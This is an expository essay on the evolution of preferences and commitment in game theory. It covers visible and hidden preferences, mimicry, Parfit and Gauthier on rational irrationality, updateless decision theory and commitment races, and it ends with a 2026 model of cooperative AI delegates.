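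When preferences are hidden, people respond only to what they expect from the population, so a newcomer's preferences don't affect anyone else's behaviour. Someone who maximises the material payoff then does at least as well as anyone else, for the same reason that a secret contract cannot commit a manager. In the prisoner's dilemma, that person defects, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

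Most real cases lie between these extremes. Dekel and colleagues found that, among outcomes in which nobody randomises, stable ones must still be efficient when preferences are almost always visible, and must still be Nash equilibria when preferences are almost always hidden. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee stability. When preferences are completely hidden, every strict equilibrium is stable, but even slight visibility can make an inefficient one unstable.

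For example, guilt can spread in a population where everyone defects in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose people recognise each other's preferences with probability p, and newcomers feel enough guilt to cooperate when they recognise one of their own, but otherwise defect. Mutual defection gives each player 1, and cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Newcomers who meet each other therefore average 1 + 2p each, which is more than the 1 that defectors get from everyone as long as p is above zero.

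Universal cooperation may not be stable either. If everyone cooperates except with people they recognise as defectors, a lone defector gets 1 when recognised and 4 otherwise. On average, this is more than the cooperators' 3 if p is below one third. When p lies between zero and one third, each type can therefore invade a population of the other. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, note more generally that when preferences are partially visible, efficiency and Nash equilibrium can conflict, so there may be no stable outcome.

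The fragility of strict equilibria depends on a special assumption, noted by Pardo (2015) in *A Note on The Evolution of Preferences*, that people in the model may fail to see another person's preferences but never misread them. The published version, *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017), shows that if the signal about preferences is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria are stable, however often people receive it.

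A newcomer who mistakes a defector for another newcomer cooperates and loses 1. Suppose newcomers give a recognisable sign in 10 per cent of encounters and defectors give it by accident in 1 per cent. Newcomers who cooperate whenever they see the sign then earn less than defectors until they make up about 5.6 per cent of the population. If defectors give the sign in 9 per cent of encounters, newcomers earn less than defectors at any share of the population.

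### Why almost any bias can survive

Economists have often defended the assumption that firms maximise profit by arguing, as Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman did, that competition drives out firms that pursue anything else. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2003), in *What to Maximize if You Must*, argue that this reasoning fails in almost every strategic interaction. They consider games in which people choose an amount, such as effort or output, from a continuous range. A person's preferences can depart from the material payoff because of, for example, altruism, spite, overconfidence or a concern for status. For almost every combination of a game and a type of departure, some degree of departure raises the person's material payoff.

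A small increase in τ changes the material payoff in two ways:

change in payoff = (effect of own action × change in own action) + (effect of other's action × change in other's action)

At τ = 0 the person is playing a best reply, so a slight change in their own action barely affects their payoff and the first term is zero. The second term is almost never zero, because the other person sees the departure and responds. (Making a central banker slightly more conservative is worthwhile for a similar reason.) Depending on the sign of the second term, either a little altruism or a little spite helps and the other hurts, so a population in which nobody has any bias cannot last.

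Heifetz and colleagues work through an example in which each person chooses an effort x. With their parameter α set at 15, person 1's material payoff is

(15 − b·x₂ − x₁)x₁

Each person may overestimate the return to a unit of effort by τ. If b is positive, the two are rivals and each one's effort hurts the other. If b is negative, they are partners and each one's effort helps the other. The population converges on

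τ = 15b² / (4 + 2b − b²)

which is above zero unless b is zero, so people become overconfident in both cases.

| | Evolved overestimate (τ) | Each earns without bias | Each earns with the evolved bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rivals (b = 0.5)** | 0.79 | 36 | 34.9 |
| **Partners (b = −0.5)** | 1.36 | 100 | 104.1 |

An overconfident rival works harder, which makes the other rival cut back, but when both are overconfident, both lose. An overconfident partner also works harder, which encourages the other partner to do the same, and both gain.

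As b approaches 1, the example becomes the quantity game behind the sales race, and the evolved overestimate approaches 3. Owners in that race chose α = 0.4, so their managers ignore 3 of each unit's cost of 5. Selection therefore produces the same distortion as competition between owners, although only the owners calculate it.

The formula that Heifetz and colleagues give for the direction of the bias implies that altruism spreads when actions are strategic complements and spite spreads when they are strategic substitutes. Gamba reports that Helmut Bester and Güth similarly found that visible altruism spreads when there are strategic complementarities. Owners who wrote relative-profit contracts followed the same pattern, putting a positive weight on the rival's profit when firms competed on price and a negative weight when they competed on quantity.

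The bias shrinks as people see each other's preferences less often, but it disappears only if they never see them. In the example with rivals, the overestimate falls from 0.79 to 0.40 if people see each other's preferences in half of their encounters, and to 0.08 if they see them in one encounter in ten.

*The dynamic evolution of preferences* cites studies that find overconfidence among physicians, engineers, entrepreneurs, negotiators and others. These findings fit the theory but support it weakly, because the theory predicts overconfidence only where others see it and react. That condition plausibly holds for negotiators and for entrepreneurs deciding whether to enter a market. An engineer who is too sure of a calculation gains nothing from a rival's response, so some overconfidence must have another cause.

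### Efficient cooperation or wasteful aggression?

When preferences are visible, Dekel and colleagues find that only efficient outcomes are stable, but in Heifetz and colleagues' example, rivals settle on overconfidence that makes them both poorer. The rivals would do best if each chose an effort of 5, earning 37.5 each instead of 34.9. The efficiency argument implies that newcomers should be able to exploit this by acting like everyone else towards the existing population but choosing 5 with each other.

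Heifetz and colleagues' model has no such newcomers. People can differ only in how overconfident they are, and each pair plays a game with a single equilibrium, so two newcomers with the usual degree of overconfidence will behave like everybody else. A less confident newcomer could choose a lower effort, but would do so against everyone, and the others would take advantage of it.

In Dekel and colleagues' model, by contrast, any preferences over outcomes can appear, and a game between the same two people may have several equilibria. When the guilt-prone newcomers play each other in the prisoner's dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria, because each prefers to match the other's choice. Newcomers succeed if they settle on cooperation, and an outcome counts as stable only if it can withstand newcomers who might do so.

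The games differ as well. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone who values the other player's payoff a quarter as much as their own still defects, because cooperating lowers their own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, which is worth only 0.75 to them. A slight bias therefore changes nobody's behaviour. Heifetz and colleagues acknowledge that their argument about small biases does not cover games with a limited list of actions.

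Which result is more realistic depends on the trait. Overconfidence comes in degrees and probably affects how a person deals with everyone, so the model of Heifetz and colleagues seems to describe it better. The efficiency result requires much more, since the right preferences have to arise and the people who hold them have to reach the right equilibrium. It is more plausible for groups whose members can talk to or recognise each other.

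Allowing more kinds of preferences changes the answer again. People in Dekel and colleagues' model care only about outcomes, so they cannot prefer to cooperate with one kind of person and not another. Herold and Kuzmics studied preferences that also depend on the other person's type, and an older version of their paper was subtitled "Almost anything is stable". *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) finds that when preferences are visible, the results also depend heavily on how stability is defined and how many separate populations there are.

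### Blushing, guilt and anger

Robert Frank used the same logic to explain emotions. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) points out that a blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known to blush can be a great advantage in situations that require trust. A shopkeeper who needs someone to handle cash unsupervised would rather hire a person who couldn't hide a theft. Frank's model concerns problems that people can solve only by binding themselves to do something that will later seem unattractive. He developed the argument in a book the following year.

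Guilt makes a promise to cooperate believable because it takes away the temptation to exploit a partner. Anger makes a threat believable because an angry person may retaliate even when it no longer brings any benefit. In both cases the emotion helps only if other people know about it in advance. Someone whose anger comes as a surprise suffers the losses from retaliating without having deterred anyone.

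Frank's theory therefore works only if people can judge each other's character. He, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this in an experiment published in 1993. Strangers talked in small groups before playing a prisoner's dilemma once, and each predicted what the others would do. They predicted both cooperation and defection better than chance.

But judging character better than chance may not be enough for honest people to earn more than cheats. Suppose honest people cooperate with anyone who seems honest, and cheats always defect. With the payoffs above, honest people who judge character correctly 90 per cent of the time earn more than cheats if at least a sixteenth of the population is honest. At 75 per cent accuracy, at least a quarter must be honest. At 60 per cent or less, honest people never earn more than cheats. The required accuracy would be lower if cooperation brought larger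 gains. Because a conversation reveals much more than a glance, the experiment is also weak evidence of how well people judge strangers they have barely met.

### People who fake the signs

If a blush or an open face wins people's trust, someone who can imitate it without being honest does even better. Suppose everyone in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates with anyone who looks like a cooperator, and a few defectors arrive who look the same as cooperators. A look-alike gets 4 from each cooperator, while cooperators get 3 from each other. Whatever the mix, look-alikes earn 1 more than cooperators, so they spread until the sign no longer indicates cooperation and everyone gets 1.

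Larry Samuelson raised this objection in 2001, arguing in a passage Gamba quotes that the indirect evolutionary approach can meet it only if the models themselves explain why preferences are observable. Robson and Samuelson repeated the point in 2011. Advocates of the approach often say that tightened lips or flashing eyes reveal a person's feelings, but these signals and their link to feelings also evolved. In the words that Heller and Mohlin quote, "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible". Animals mimic each other, and some people make a living by misleading others about their intentions.

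Frank's answer is that faking has a drawback. As Heifetz and colleagues describe it, blushing, rapid breathing and tense muscles are automatic reactions, which help people survive sudden danger. A mutant who could control them consciously could lie without detection, but would react more slowly to a predator.

Heifetz and colleagues add this cost to their example. Each person has a true and an apparent level of overconfidence, and their payoff falls by c times the square of the difference. The following results are for rivals at b = 0.5.

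| Cost of faking (c) | True overestimate | Apparent overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.80 |

People end up looking more overconfident than they are. When faking is easy, they look almost as overconfident as when it is very hard, but most of the bias they show is faked. If faking took no effort, others would ignore the signal and the bias would disappear. In this example, mimicry therefore weakens the commitment gradually as faking gets easier, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma a perfect mimic destroys it.

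Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences. People in their model differ in cognitive sophistication. Greater sophistication directly lowers fitness but gives a person some chance of deceiving someone less sophisticated. A deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If neither person deceives the other, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium.

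Heller and Mohlin find that in almost all games, only efficient outcomes can be stable. If the game also has an action that punishes a deviator, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. This is the lowest available ratio of the cost of extra sophistication to the chance that it will deceive the least sophisticated people.

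In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 4 − 3 = 1. Suppose extra sophistication lowers a player's payoff by 0.6 and deceives others half the time. The effective cost is then 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, which exceeds the gain, so cooperation is stable. A deceiver who defects when the deception works and cooperates when it doesn't would average 3.5 − 0.6 = 2.9, less than the 3 that honest cooperators get. If sophistication lowered the payoff by only 0.4, the deceiver would average 3.1 and cooperation would be unstable.

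Even when deception is easy, mutual defection is not stable, because only efficient outcomes can be. The prisoner's dilemma therefore has no stable outcome when deception is easy, which suggests that cooperation might repeatedly break down and recover. However easy deception is, it does not undermine an efficient outcome that is already a Nash equilibrium of the material game, because nobody gains by deviating from it.

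This answers much of Samuelson's objection, but not all of it. Heller and Mohlin assume that equally sophisticated people see each other's preferences perfectly and so can't fool each other. They also stress how much their results depend on what happens when there is no deception. If equally sophisticated people could fool each other, the secret handshake that rules out inefficient outcomes would be much less reliable.

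### Altruists whom nobody recognises

Gamba asks whether unselfish preferences need to be visible to spread. The standard result for hidden preferences assumes that selfish people know how others behave, so they always find the most profitable action. People who learn only from their own experience may never find out how others behave.

Her example is a three-stage *centipede game*, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue. If player 1 stops at once, she gets 1 and player 2 gets 0. If player 2 stops next, player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 2. If both continue, player 1 makes the final choice. Stopping gives her 3 and player 2 gets 1, while continuing gives her 2 and player 2 gets 4. Altruists want the highest total, so they always continue. Selfish people believe others are unlikely to continue, so they stop at the first opportunity.

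If a fraction q of the population is altruistic and everyone plays both roles equally often, altruists average 3q and selfish people average 0.5 + q. Altruists therefore do better once they make up more than a quarter of the population. A selfish player 1 never discovers her mistake, because she always stops before player 2 can continue.

A clear weakness of this argument is that unseen altruism can survive only as long as selfish people do not experiment. When almost everyone is an altruist, altruists average 3 and selfish people who stop at once average 1.5. But a selfish person who tried continuing would learn that others continue too. She could then average 3.5 by stopping at the last stage when she is player 1 and letting the altruist continue when she is player 2.

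### Meeting and choosing one's own kind

The results so far assume that people meet at random. In reality, relatives and neighbours, who often share preferences, meet each other more than chance would predict. Biologists and economists call this *assortative matching*. Heller and Mohlin note that it can help altruistic behaviour and non-materialistic preferences evolve even when nobody can see anyone's preferences.

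Suppose people in the prisoner's dilemma meet someone of their own kind with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. In a population of defectors, a rare person who always cooperates earns 3r on average, while the defectors earn 1. In a population of cooperators, a rare defector earns r + 4(1 − r) = 4 − 3r on average, while the cooperators earn 3. In both cases cooperation does better if r is above one third.

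A look-alike gains nothing from this process, because nobody relies on appearances. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, whose 2013 paper Heller and Mohlin cite, describe the surviving preferences as partly moral. People with these preferences give some weight to their own material payoff and some to what they would get if the other person acted as they do. The weight on the second, moral part equals the degree of assortment. In the example, such a person cooperates when that weight is above one third, the same threshold as before.

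Assortment explains cooperation well without treating it as a commitment. Cooperators do better because they meet more cooperators, not because others see their preferences and treat them differently. Population size can also influence behaviour without commitment. Heller and Mohlin cite work showing that spiteful behaviour can evolve in finite populations. In a small group, harming a rival can improve one's relative position even if it lowers one's own payoff.

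Visible preferences also matter when people choose their partners. If cooperators can recognise each other and refuse to pair with anyone else, they each get 3, while the defectors have to pair with each other and get 1. Ziwei Wang and Jiabin Wu model preferences that determine both whom people pair with and how they then behave. They find that a taste for efficient outcomes succeeds when it comes with a preference for partners of one's own kind. If people cannot see each other's preferences, the preference for one's own kind has to be stronger, so that people leave partnerships that might turn out badly and sort themselves into better ones.

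The freedom to leave a partner can also limit mimicry. A look-alike who defects gets 4 in the first round. If his partner then leaves and only known defectors will pair with him, he gets 1 in every later round. Over two rounds he gets 5 and a cooperator gets 6, so cheating leaves him worse off even though his first partner couldn't tell him from a cooperator. But this works only if later partners learn that he cheated, because a look-alike who can keep moving to towns where nobody knows him gets 4 every time.

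## Changing one's own preferences compared with committing to a policy

Frank argued that anger and guilt evolved because they commit people. If so, nobody chose them for that purpose, but people might also change their own preferences deliberately. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a robber who breaks into a man's house, orders him to open a safe full of gold and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one until he opens it. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can describe his car. If the man refuses, the robber may kill one child to show that he is serious.

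The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks it. He tells the robber that he loves his children and says, "So please kill them." When the robber tortures him, he asks for more. Threats can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber's best reply is to flee. The robber also has less reason to kill him, because he is in no state to remember a number plate.

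Parfit calls this case "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". It works like appointing a delegate, with the sober man as the principal, the drugged man as the delegate and the robber as the outsider. The man could instead have stayed sober and resolved to keep the safe shut whatever happened. He would have committed to a *policy*, a plan covering every situation, without changing what he wanted. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person could carry out such a resolution, and whether an act is rational just because it follows from a useful change of character.

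### Rational irrationality

Parfit thinks it is rational to take the drug but irrational to act as the man does under its influence. He is defending the *self-interest theory*, on which a rational person does whatever he can expect to be best for himself. Gauthier objected that the man's crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber that threats are pointless. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) responds with a case in which the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. When the man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, the fire achieves nothing, and it is hard to see how the drug's usefulness could make it rational to start one.

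Parfit gives a milder example that does not involve drugs. Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is to make her books as good as possible. She sometimes works until she is exhausted and depressed, and she knows this is bad for her. But her work would bore her if she cared less about it, so she is better off with the desire than without it. Parfit thinks she can consistently call her overwork irrational and refuse to change the desire that causes it. He calls this "rational irrationality".

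On Parfit's view, the man with the safe acts irrationally if he doesn't take the drug, and if he takes it he can't avoid acting irrationally afterwards. Parfit accepts this awkward consequence because he thinks any plausible theory of rationality would imply the same in such a case.

### Kavka's deterrent and toxin

In 1978 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a similar problem with deterrence. Suppose a country can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, but retaliating would kill innocent people and would not undo the attack. It seems right to form the intention and wrong to act on it. Kavka argued that a rational and morally good person could not simply form such an intention, and might first have to become less rational or less good.

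The conflict can be large even if morality is left aside. Suppose an attack would cause the country a loss of 100, and retaliating would add a loss of 200. If the chance of an attack is 20 per cent without the intention to retaliate and 1 per cent with it, the intention cuts the expected loss from 20 to 3. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliating raises the country's loss from 100 to 300.

A country that deters every attack never has to act on its intention to retaliate. In Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983, the time to act comes even after the intention has achieved its purpose. *Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers, 2010) describes a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money will be in your account hours before the time to drink, and you can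 keep it even if you don't drink. Kavka's rules also forbid you to make a bet that would force you to drink or to hire a hypnotist to implant the intention, so you can use neither Schelling's device nor Parfit's.

In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele (2021) describes the puzzle as a case where people seem to have an excellent reason to intend an act but no reason to perform it. If you know that you will have no reason to drink, you will expect not to drink, and it is hard to intend something you expect not to do. According to *On the Rationalist* (2009), Kavka therefore concluded that you cannot form the intention and so cannot win the money. A chapter in *Rational Commitment and Social Justice* (1998), a collection of essays for Kavka, contrasts this with an easier offer, in which the billionaire pays only if you drink. This offer requires more of you, but anyone willing to be ill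 for a day could win the money.

### Gauthier: if the disposition pays, so does acting on it

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, denies that acting on a rational disposition can be irrational. He compares a *straightforward maximiser*, who always does what is best for himself, with a *constrained maximiser*, who gives up an individual advantage for a fair arrangement that benefits everyone, provided the others are likely to do the same. Gauthier argues that constrained maximisers do better because other people let them into agreements that straightforward maximisers would break. He concludes that it is rational both to have this disposition and to act on it.

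Whether constrained maximisers really do better depends on how well people can read each other. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 and 0 otherwise. Let p be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for one of his own kind and cooperates with him. In all other encounters, both defect. If r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population, they average 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q and the others average 1 + 3rq. Constrained maximisers do better if

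p / q > 1 + 1 / (2r)

Successful recognition has to be more than twice as likely as exploitation when they make up half the population, and more than six times as likely when they make up a tenth. Gauthier thought the condition would often hold because people are *translucent*, meaning that others can't see their dispositions perfectly but can do better than guess.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that even an improved version of this calculation applies only to one person entering a population of people who simply follow rules. This matters because the formula treats r as given, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on what they all choose. The first constrained maximiser among straightforward ones has nobody to cooperate with and will occasionally be exploited, so he earns less than they do.

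Parfit's main objection is about useful dispositions that become harmful. In his example, you and I are alone on an island, and you threaten to blow it up unless I work as your slave. You are a *threat-fulfiller*, meaning that you carry out your threats even at your own expense. I make myself a *threat-ignorer*, and since we can read each other's dispositions, you stop threatening me. Then, in a careless moment, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. If I ignore this threat, as I am disposed to, you will carry it out and we will both die.

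According to Parfit, Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to refuse the coconut, since I had good reason to acquire the disposition. In response to such objections, he later required that I still have reason to think that acquiring it made my life go better. Parfit answers with a case in which the disposition once saved my life, so it has done me more good than harm even if it kills me now. A rescue party has also just landed, so I would lose almost nothing by handing over the coconut. Parfit concludes that refusing would surely be irrational in this case.

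Gauthier could avoid this result by saying that it is rational to act on a disposition only as long as it still benefits you to have it. But he would then lose his argument for keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps me while we are negotiating an agreement, but once you have done your part, I would be better off if I stopped being trustworthy just long enough to break my promise secretly.

MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, finds the same difficulty in a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves second. Once the other player has cooperated, the second player gains nothing more from his disposition to cooperate, so he seems to have no reason to keep it. MacIntosh considers two explanations of why the constrained maximiser still cooperates. One is a permanent mechanism, such as a strong habit or a hypnotic compulsion, that makes him cooperate whatever he now wants. That explains his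 behaviour but doesn't make it rational, and he would be "chafing at the bit". The other is that he has acquired a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference. With the payoffs above, the preference would have to be worth more than 1 to him, the gain from exploiting a cooperator. He would then cooperate willingly and rationally, but he would no longer be constrained.

MacIntosh prefers the second reading, on which Gauthier's theory is about changing one's preferences. But Gauthier often writes as if the constrained maximiser keeps his original aims and sometimes declines to pursue them, an idea that needs a separate defence.

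### Keeping one's aims and following the plan

In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, the philosopher Edward McClennen connects Gauthier's theory with his own account of *resolute choice*. A resolute person adopts the plan that serves her aims best and carries it out because she adopted it, even when, without the plan, she would have preferred to do something else. A person who judges each act afresh can foresee that she would abandon such a plan, so she must either settle for a worse one or pay for something that binds her, such as a drug, a bet or a delegate. The resolute person avoids that expense, and McClennen's best argument is that she does better by the aims they share. In the toxin puzzle, she drinks the toxin and is ill for a day but a million dollars richer, while the other person stays healthy and wins nothing.

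*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, goes further because it does not require a prior plan. The decision-maker follows the policy that would have had the best expected result, judged by the beliefs she held before learning her situation and counting each policy's effect on anyone who can predict it. Her values stay the same. In the deterrence example, she retaliates if the attacker can predict her policy, because a policy of retaliating has an expected loss of 3, compared with 20 for a policy of holding back.

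A thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov shows how demanding this is. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicted that you would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and he asks for the money. You made no promise, had never heard of the game, and know that you will get nothing in return. An updateless person pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average.

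People who judge acts one by one find this hard to accept. The philosopher David Lewis agreed that intending to retaliate could be rational, but denied that retaliating would be. Gauthier replied that an action necessary to a rational policy cannot be irrational. Parfit answered that only the intention is necessary to the policy, and that the act is an unwelcome side effect. He asked why a deterrer whose threat has failed should "remain faithful now".

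A defender of policies can say that the benefit cannot be had without the side effect, because an attacker who predicts accurately will expect retaliation only from someone who would retaliate. Parfit can accept this, since he agrees that it would be better to be the sort of person who retaliates. He denies only that this makes retaliating rational when the time comes.

The two sides therefore agree about which dispositions benefit the people who have them. They disagree partly about how to use the word "rational", but the answer people accept can affect what they are able to do. Gauthier claimed that nobody who thought retaliation irrational could intend it. If he was right, people may benefit from believing that following a policy is rational. Parfit points out that this benefit would not make the belief true, just as a demon who rewarded people for believing that rational acts require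 a pink bow tie would not make that belief true. Shelly Kagan put the problem as a dilemma. If the self-interest theory is correct, Gauthier's rival theory is false. If the self-interest theory is incorrect, the fact that it implies that people should believe Gauthier's theory does not support his theory.

### When both routes produce the same behaviour

In a single fixed game, an observer might not be able to tell a changed preference from a policy, because someone who cares only about doing what a plan prescribes will also follow it. In the four-outcome game at the start, a person who has come to prefer Bottom and a person who has resolved to play Bottom both play it, and an outsider who knows this plays Right.

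Plans that involve chance are harder to reproduce by changing one's preferences. In that game, the ideal commitment was to play Bottom just over a third of the time. Someone committed to a policy can roll a die and act on the result, but someone who maximises expected utility will mix two actions only if he is indifferent between them, and then he has no reason to mix them in the right proportions.

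Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, show that preferences can still determine how often each action is played when both players have those preferences. Suppose each player plans to cooperate 80 per cent of the time, and values cooperating with a defector at 0.8, defecting against a cooperator at 0.2, and matching the other's action at 0. If the other player cooperates 80 per cent of the time, cooperating is worth 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on average and defecting is worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the player is indifferent. Defecting would be better if the other cooperated more often, and cooperating would be better if the other cooperated less often. The only equilibrium in which both players behave alike is therefore the one in which each cooperates 80 per cent of the time. Herold and Kuzmics prove that suitable preferences exist for any mixture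 of any finite number of actions.

### Where the two routes part

Changing one's preferences and committing to a policy can lead to different choices when something unplanned happens. Suppose that in one game in a hundred, playing Bottom would reduce the player's payoff by an extra 50. Someone who simply wants to play Bottom will still play it, while someone following a policy can ask what exception would have been worth including from the start. A policy of playing Bottom except in such emergencies would still have worked, because the outsider plays Right as long as the chance of Bottom is above one third. The conservative central banker had a similar drawback, since a preference for low inflation also distorted the response to every shock.

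But exceptions can weaken a commitment, so a preference without them is harder to exploit, though cruder. Gauthier argued that someone disposed to ignore threats might reasonably refuse to allow any exceptions, because each one could reduce the value of the disposition in advance. If I ignore threats except when ignoring them would be disastrous, you can exploit the exception by threatening disaster.

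Changed preferences also affect a person's behaviour in other games. The drug that protects the man's gold also makes him burn his manuscripts, and a proud responder refuses a low offer even when the proposer could not have known that he was proud. Someone following a policy accepts that offer, because no policy of hers could have improved it. Preferences could in principle be just as selective. Herold and Kuzmics consider people who play many games, always know which one they are playing, and have separate preferences for each. Such people can do worse in some games than they could have guaranteed themselves, provided they do well enough on average. But having separate preferences for every game is very like having a policy, and it is hard to imagine a drug that would produce such preferences.

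The routes also differ in whether the person will want to reverse them. Someone whose preferences have changed usually does not want the old ones back, because he would then do less of what he now wants. This makes the change a strong commitment, but a dangerous one if it was a mistake. Parfit's drug avoids this danger only because it wears off. Someone who follows a policy still has her original aims, so she would welcome any release the policy allows, such as the end of a negotiation. For the same reason, she is always exposed to the temptation MacIntosh describes, to drop the plan once it has had its intended effect.

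The last difference is that a policy can depend on the other side's motives or on their own policy, as in the programs that read each other. On the island, I might want to ignore threats but respect warnings. Parfit calls it a *warning* if you say you will do something that would be worse for me but not for you, and a *threat* if it would be worse for both of us. Suppose you say you will cut down my favourite tree unless I give you a coconut. I lose the same tree whether you want the firewood or only want to pressure me. If I care only about the coconut and the tree, I can't treat the two cases differently, but I can commit to a policy of giving you the coconut only if you want the firewood.

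Preferences can do this too if they depend on whom a person is dealing with, and that changes which behaviour can last. Suppose everyone in the prisoner's dilemma has preferences that lead them to cooperate half the time with their own kind, but to hurt anyone else as much as possible. They average 2 with each other, whereas full cooperation would give them 3. A few newcomers then arrive who cooperate fully among themselves. This secret handshake would succeed if people cared only about outcomes. Here, though, the others recognise the newcomers and defect against them, so the newcomers get at most 1 from those encounters. They do better overall than the others only if they make up more than a third of the population.

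Herold and Kuzmics prove that when people almost always see each other's preferences, discriminating preferences of this kind can sustain any symmetric outcome that gives people more than they could guarantee themselves. The theory then predicts very little about how people will behave, except that they will discriminate. Preferences over outcomes alone are also vulnerable to slow change. In a population of cooperators, some people might treat everyone present as the others do, but care so much about a type that has not yet appeared that they would cooperate with it even if it defected. They earn as much as everyone else, so chance could make them common. If that type then arrives, it can defect and earn a payoff of 4 against each of them.

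Preferences that depend on each other can be contradictory, as can promises that respond to each other. For example, one person may be happy only when another is unhappy, while the other is happy only when the first is happy. Herold and Kuzmics avoid this by giving each type a label that preferences can refer to, an idea they borrow from Kalai and colleagues. Once preferences can refer to types, changing one's preferences differs from committing to a policy mainly in whose aims guide the person afterwards, and no longer mainly in what each can express.

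### What an outsider could check

The robber has good evidence that the man's preferences have changed, because he sees the man drink the drug, knows what it does, and might recognise the look in his eyes. A resolution has no such visible cause. If the man were sober and said he would never open the safe, the robber could not easily tell whether he was bluffing and would have strong reason to test him.

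To rely on someone else's policy, an outsider has to know what the policy is and that its owner will follow it even when doing so hurts her. Knowing her aims doesn't help, because in those cases they favour departing from the policy. Kavka's billionaire solves this problem with a machine that reads intentions, and program equilibrium solves it with readable code. People who have neither must rely on the owner's record of following the policy when it hurt her, which takes time to build and provides little evidence about situations that have never come up.

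Preferences are also hard to check. Herold and Kuzmics note that an outsider could in principle learn a person's preferences over outcomes by asking how she would respond to each action. Preferences that depend on the other player's type would take many more questions to learn, and people have a reason to lie in both cases. Herold and Kuzmics therefore assume that people can tell types apart, as if they could see or smell a difference in genetic code. In the prisoner's dilemma, a person only needs to recognise when the other player is not of her own kind, so that she can defect.

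Faking is a problem here, as it was with blushing. Gauthier relied on translucency to rule it out, but Parfit reports that he later gave up the claim that people could not deceive each other. Parfit thinks Gauthier's argument needs that claim. Any policy that works by being known needs it too.

### Racing to commit first

Even if policies were easy to read, it would matter who committed to one first. On Parfit's island, I escape slavery by becoming a threat-ignorer, but only because you had not already threatened to ignore any such change. If you had, my becoming a threat-ignorer would have got us both killed. Each of us therefore has a reason to commit before the other.

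Suppose two people must divide 10. Each can either be flexible, asking for half but settling for 2 if necessary, or commit to refusing anything less than 8.

| | Other is flexible | Other commits to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Flexible** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **Commits to 8** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

Whoever visibly commits first gets 8. If neither can see whether the other has committed, each commits 60 per cent of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. They average 3.2 each, less than if both had stayed flexible, because 36 per cent of the time both commit and get nothing. The owners who paid for extra sales still made some profit when both did so.

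Updateless choice does not remove the problem. An updateless person may refuse to give way even when the other side has committed first, since a policy of giving way would encourage others to commit first. This reduces the advantage of committing early. But if both sides reason this way and each expects the other to yield, both will insist on 8. Daniel Kokotajlo, who called this problem a "commitment race" in 2019, emphasised that hurrying makes it worse, because the earlier someone commits, the less they have thought about what the other side might do.

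A more careful policy could discourage the race. Someone might accept an equal split but refuse a demand for 8 40 per cent of the time. Demanding 8 would then yield an average of 4.8, less than the 5 from an equal split. She loses 2 whenever she refuses, so she must be willing to follow the policy, and the other person must read it before he commits himself.

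## An AI delegate that cannot defect

People can rarely prove which policy they will follow, but they might be able to show others which AI system is acting for them. If that system cannot cheat, nobody has to judge its user's character. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) model people who can choose such a system. They find that it produces cooperation that would not otherwise happen, but that it also gradually leads fewer people to want to use it.

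### Choosing an AI before playing

In the model, people meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma once, with an AI acting for each of them. Each person first chooses between a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, and an unconstrained AI, which can cooperate or defect as its user wishes. Both cost nothing. The two people see each other's choice of AI, but not each other's preferences, and then act simultaneously.

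Let R be the payoff from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection, T from defecting against a cooperator and S from cooperating with a defector. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, these are 3, 1, 4 and 0. Selfish people care only about these material payoffs. *Conditional cooperators* get an extra benefit b from mutual cooperation. If b is 2, they value mutual cooperation at 5, so they prefer to cooperate with a cooperator and to defect against a defector.

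Suppose first that there is no AI. A conditional cooperator who expects the other person to cooperate with probability p gets 5p on average by cooperating and 4p + (1 − p) by defecting, so cooperating is better if p is above one half. Selfish people always defect, so p cannot exceed the share of conditional cooperators in the population. Cooperation therefore requires that share to be at least

κ = (P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S)

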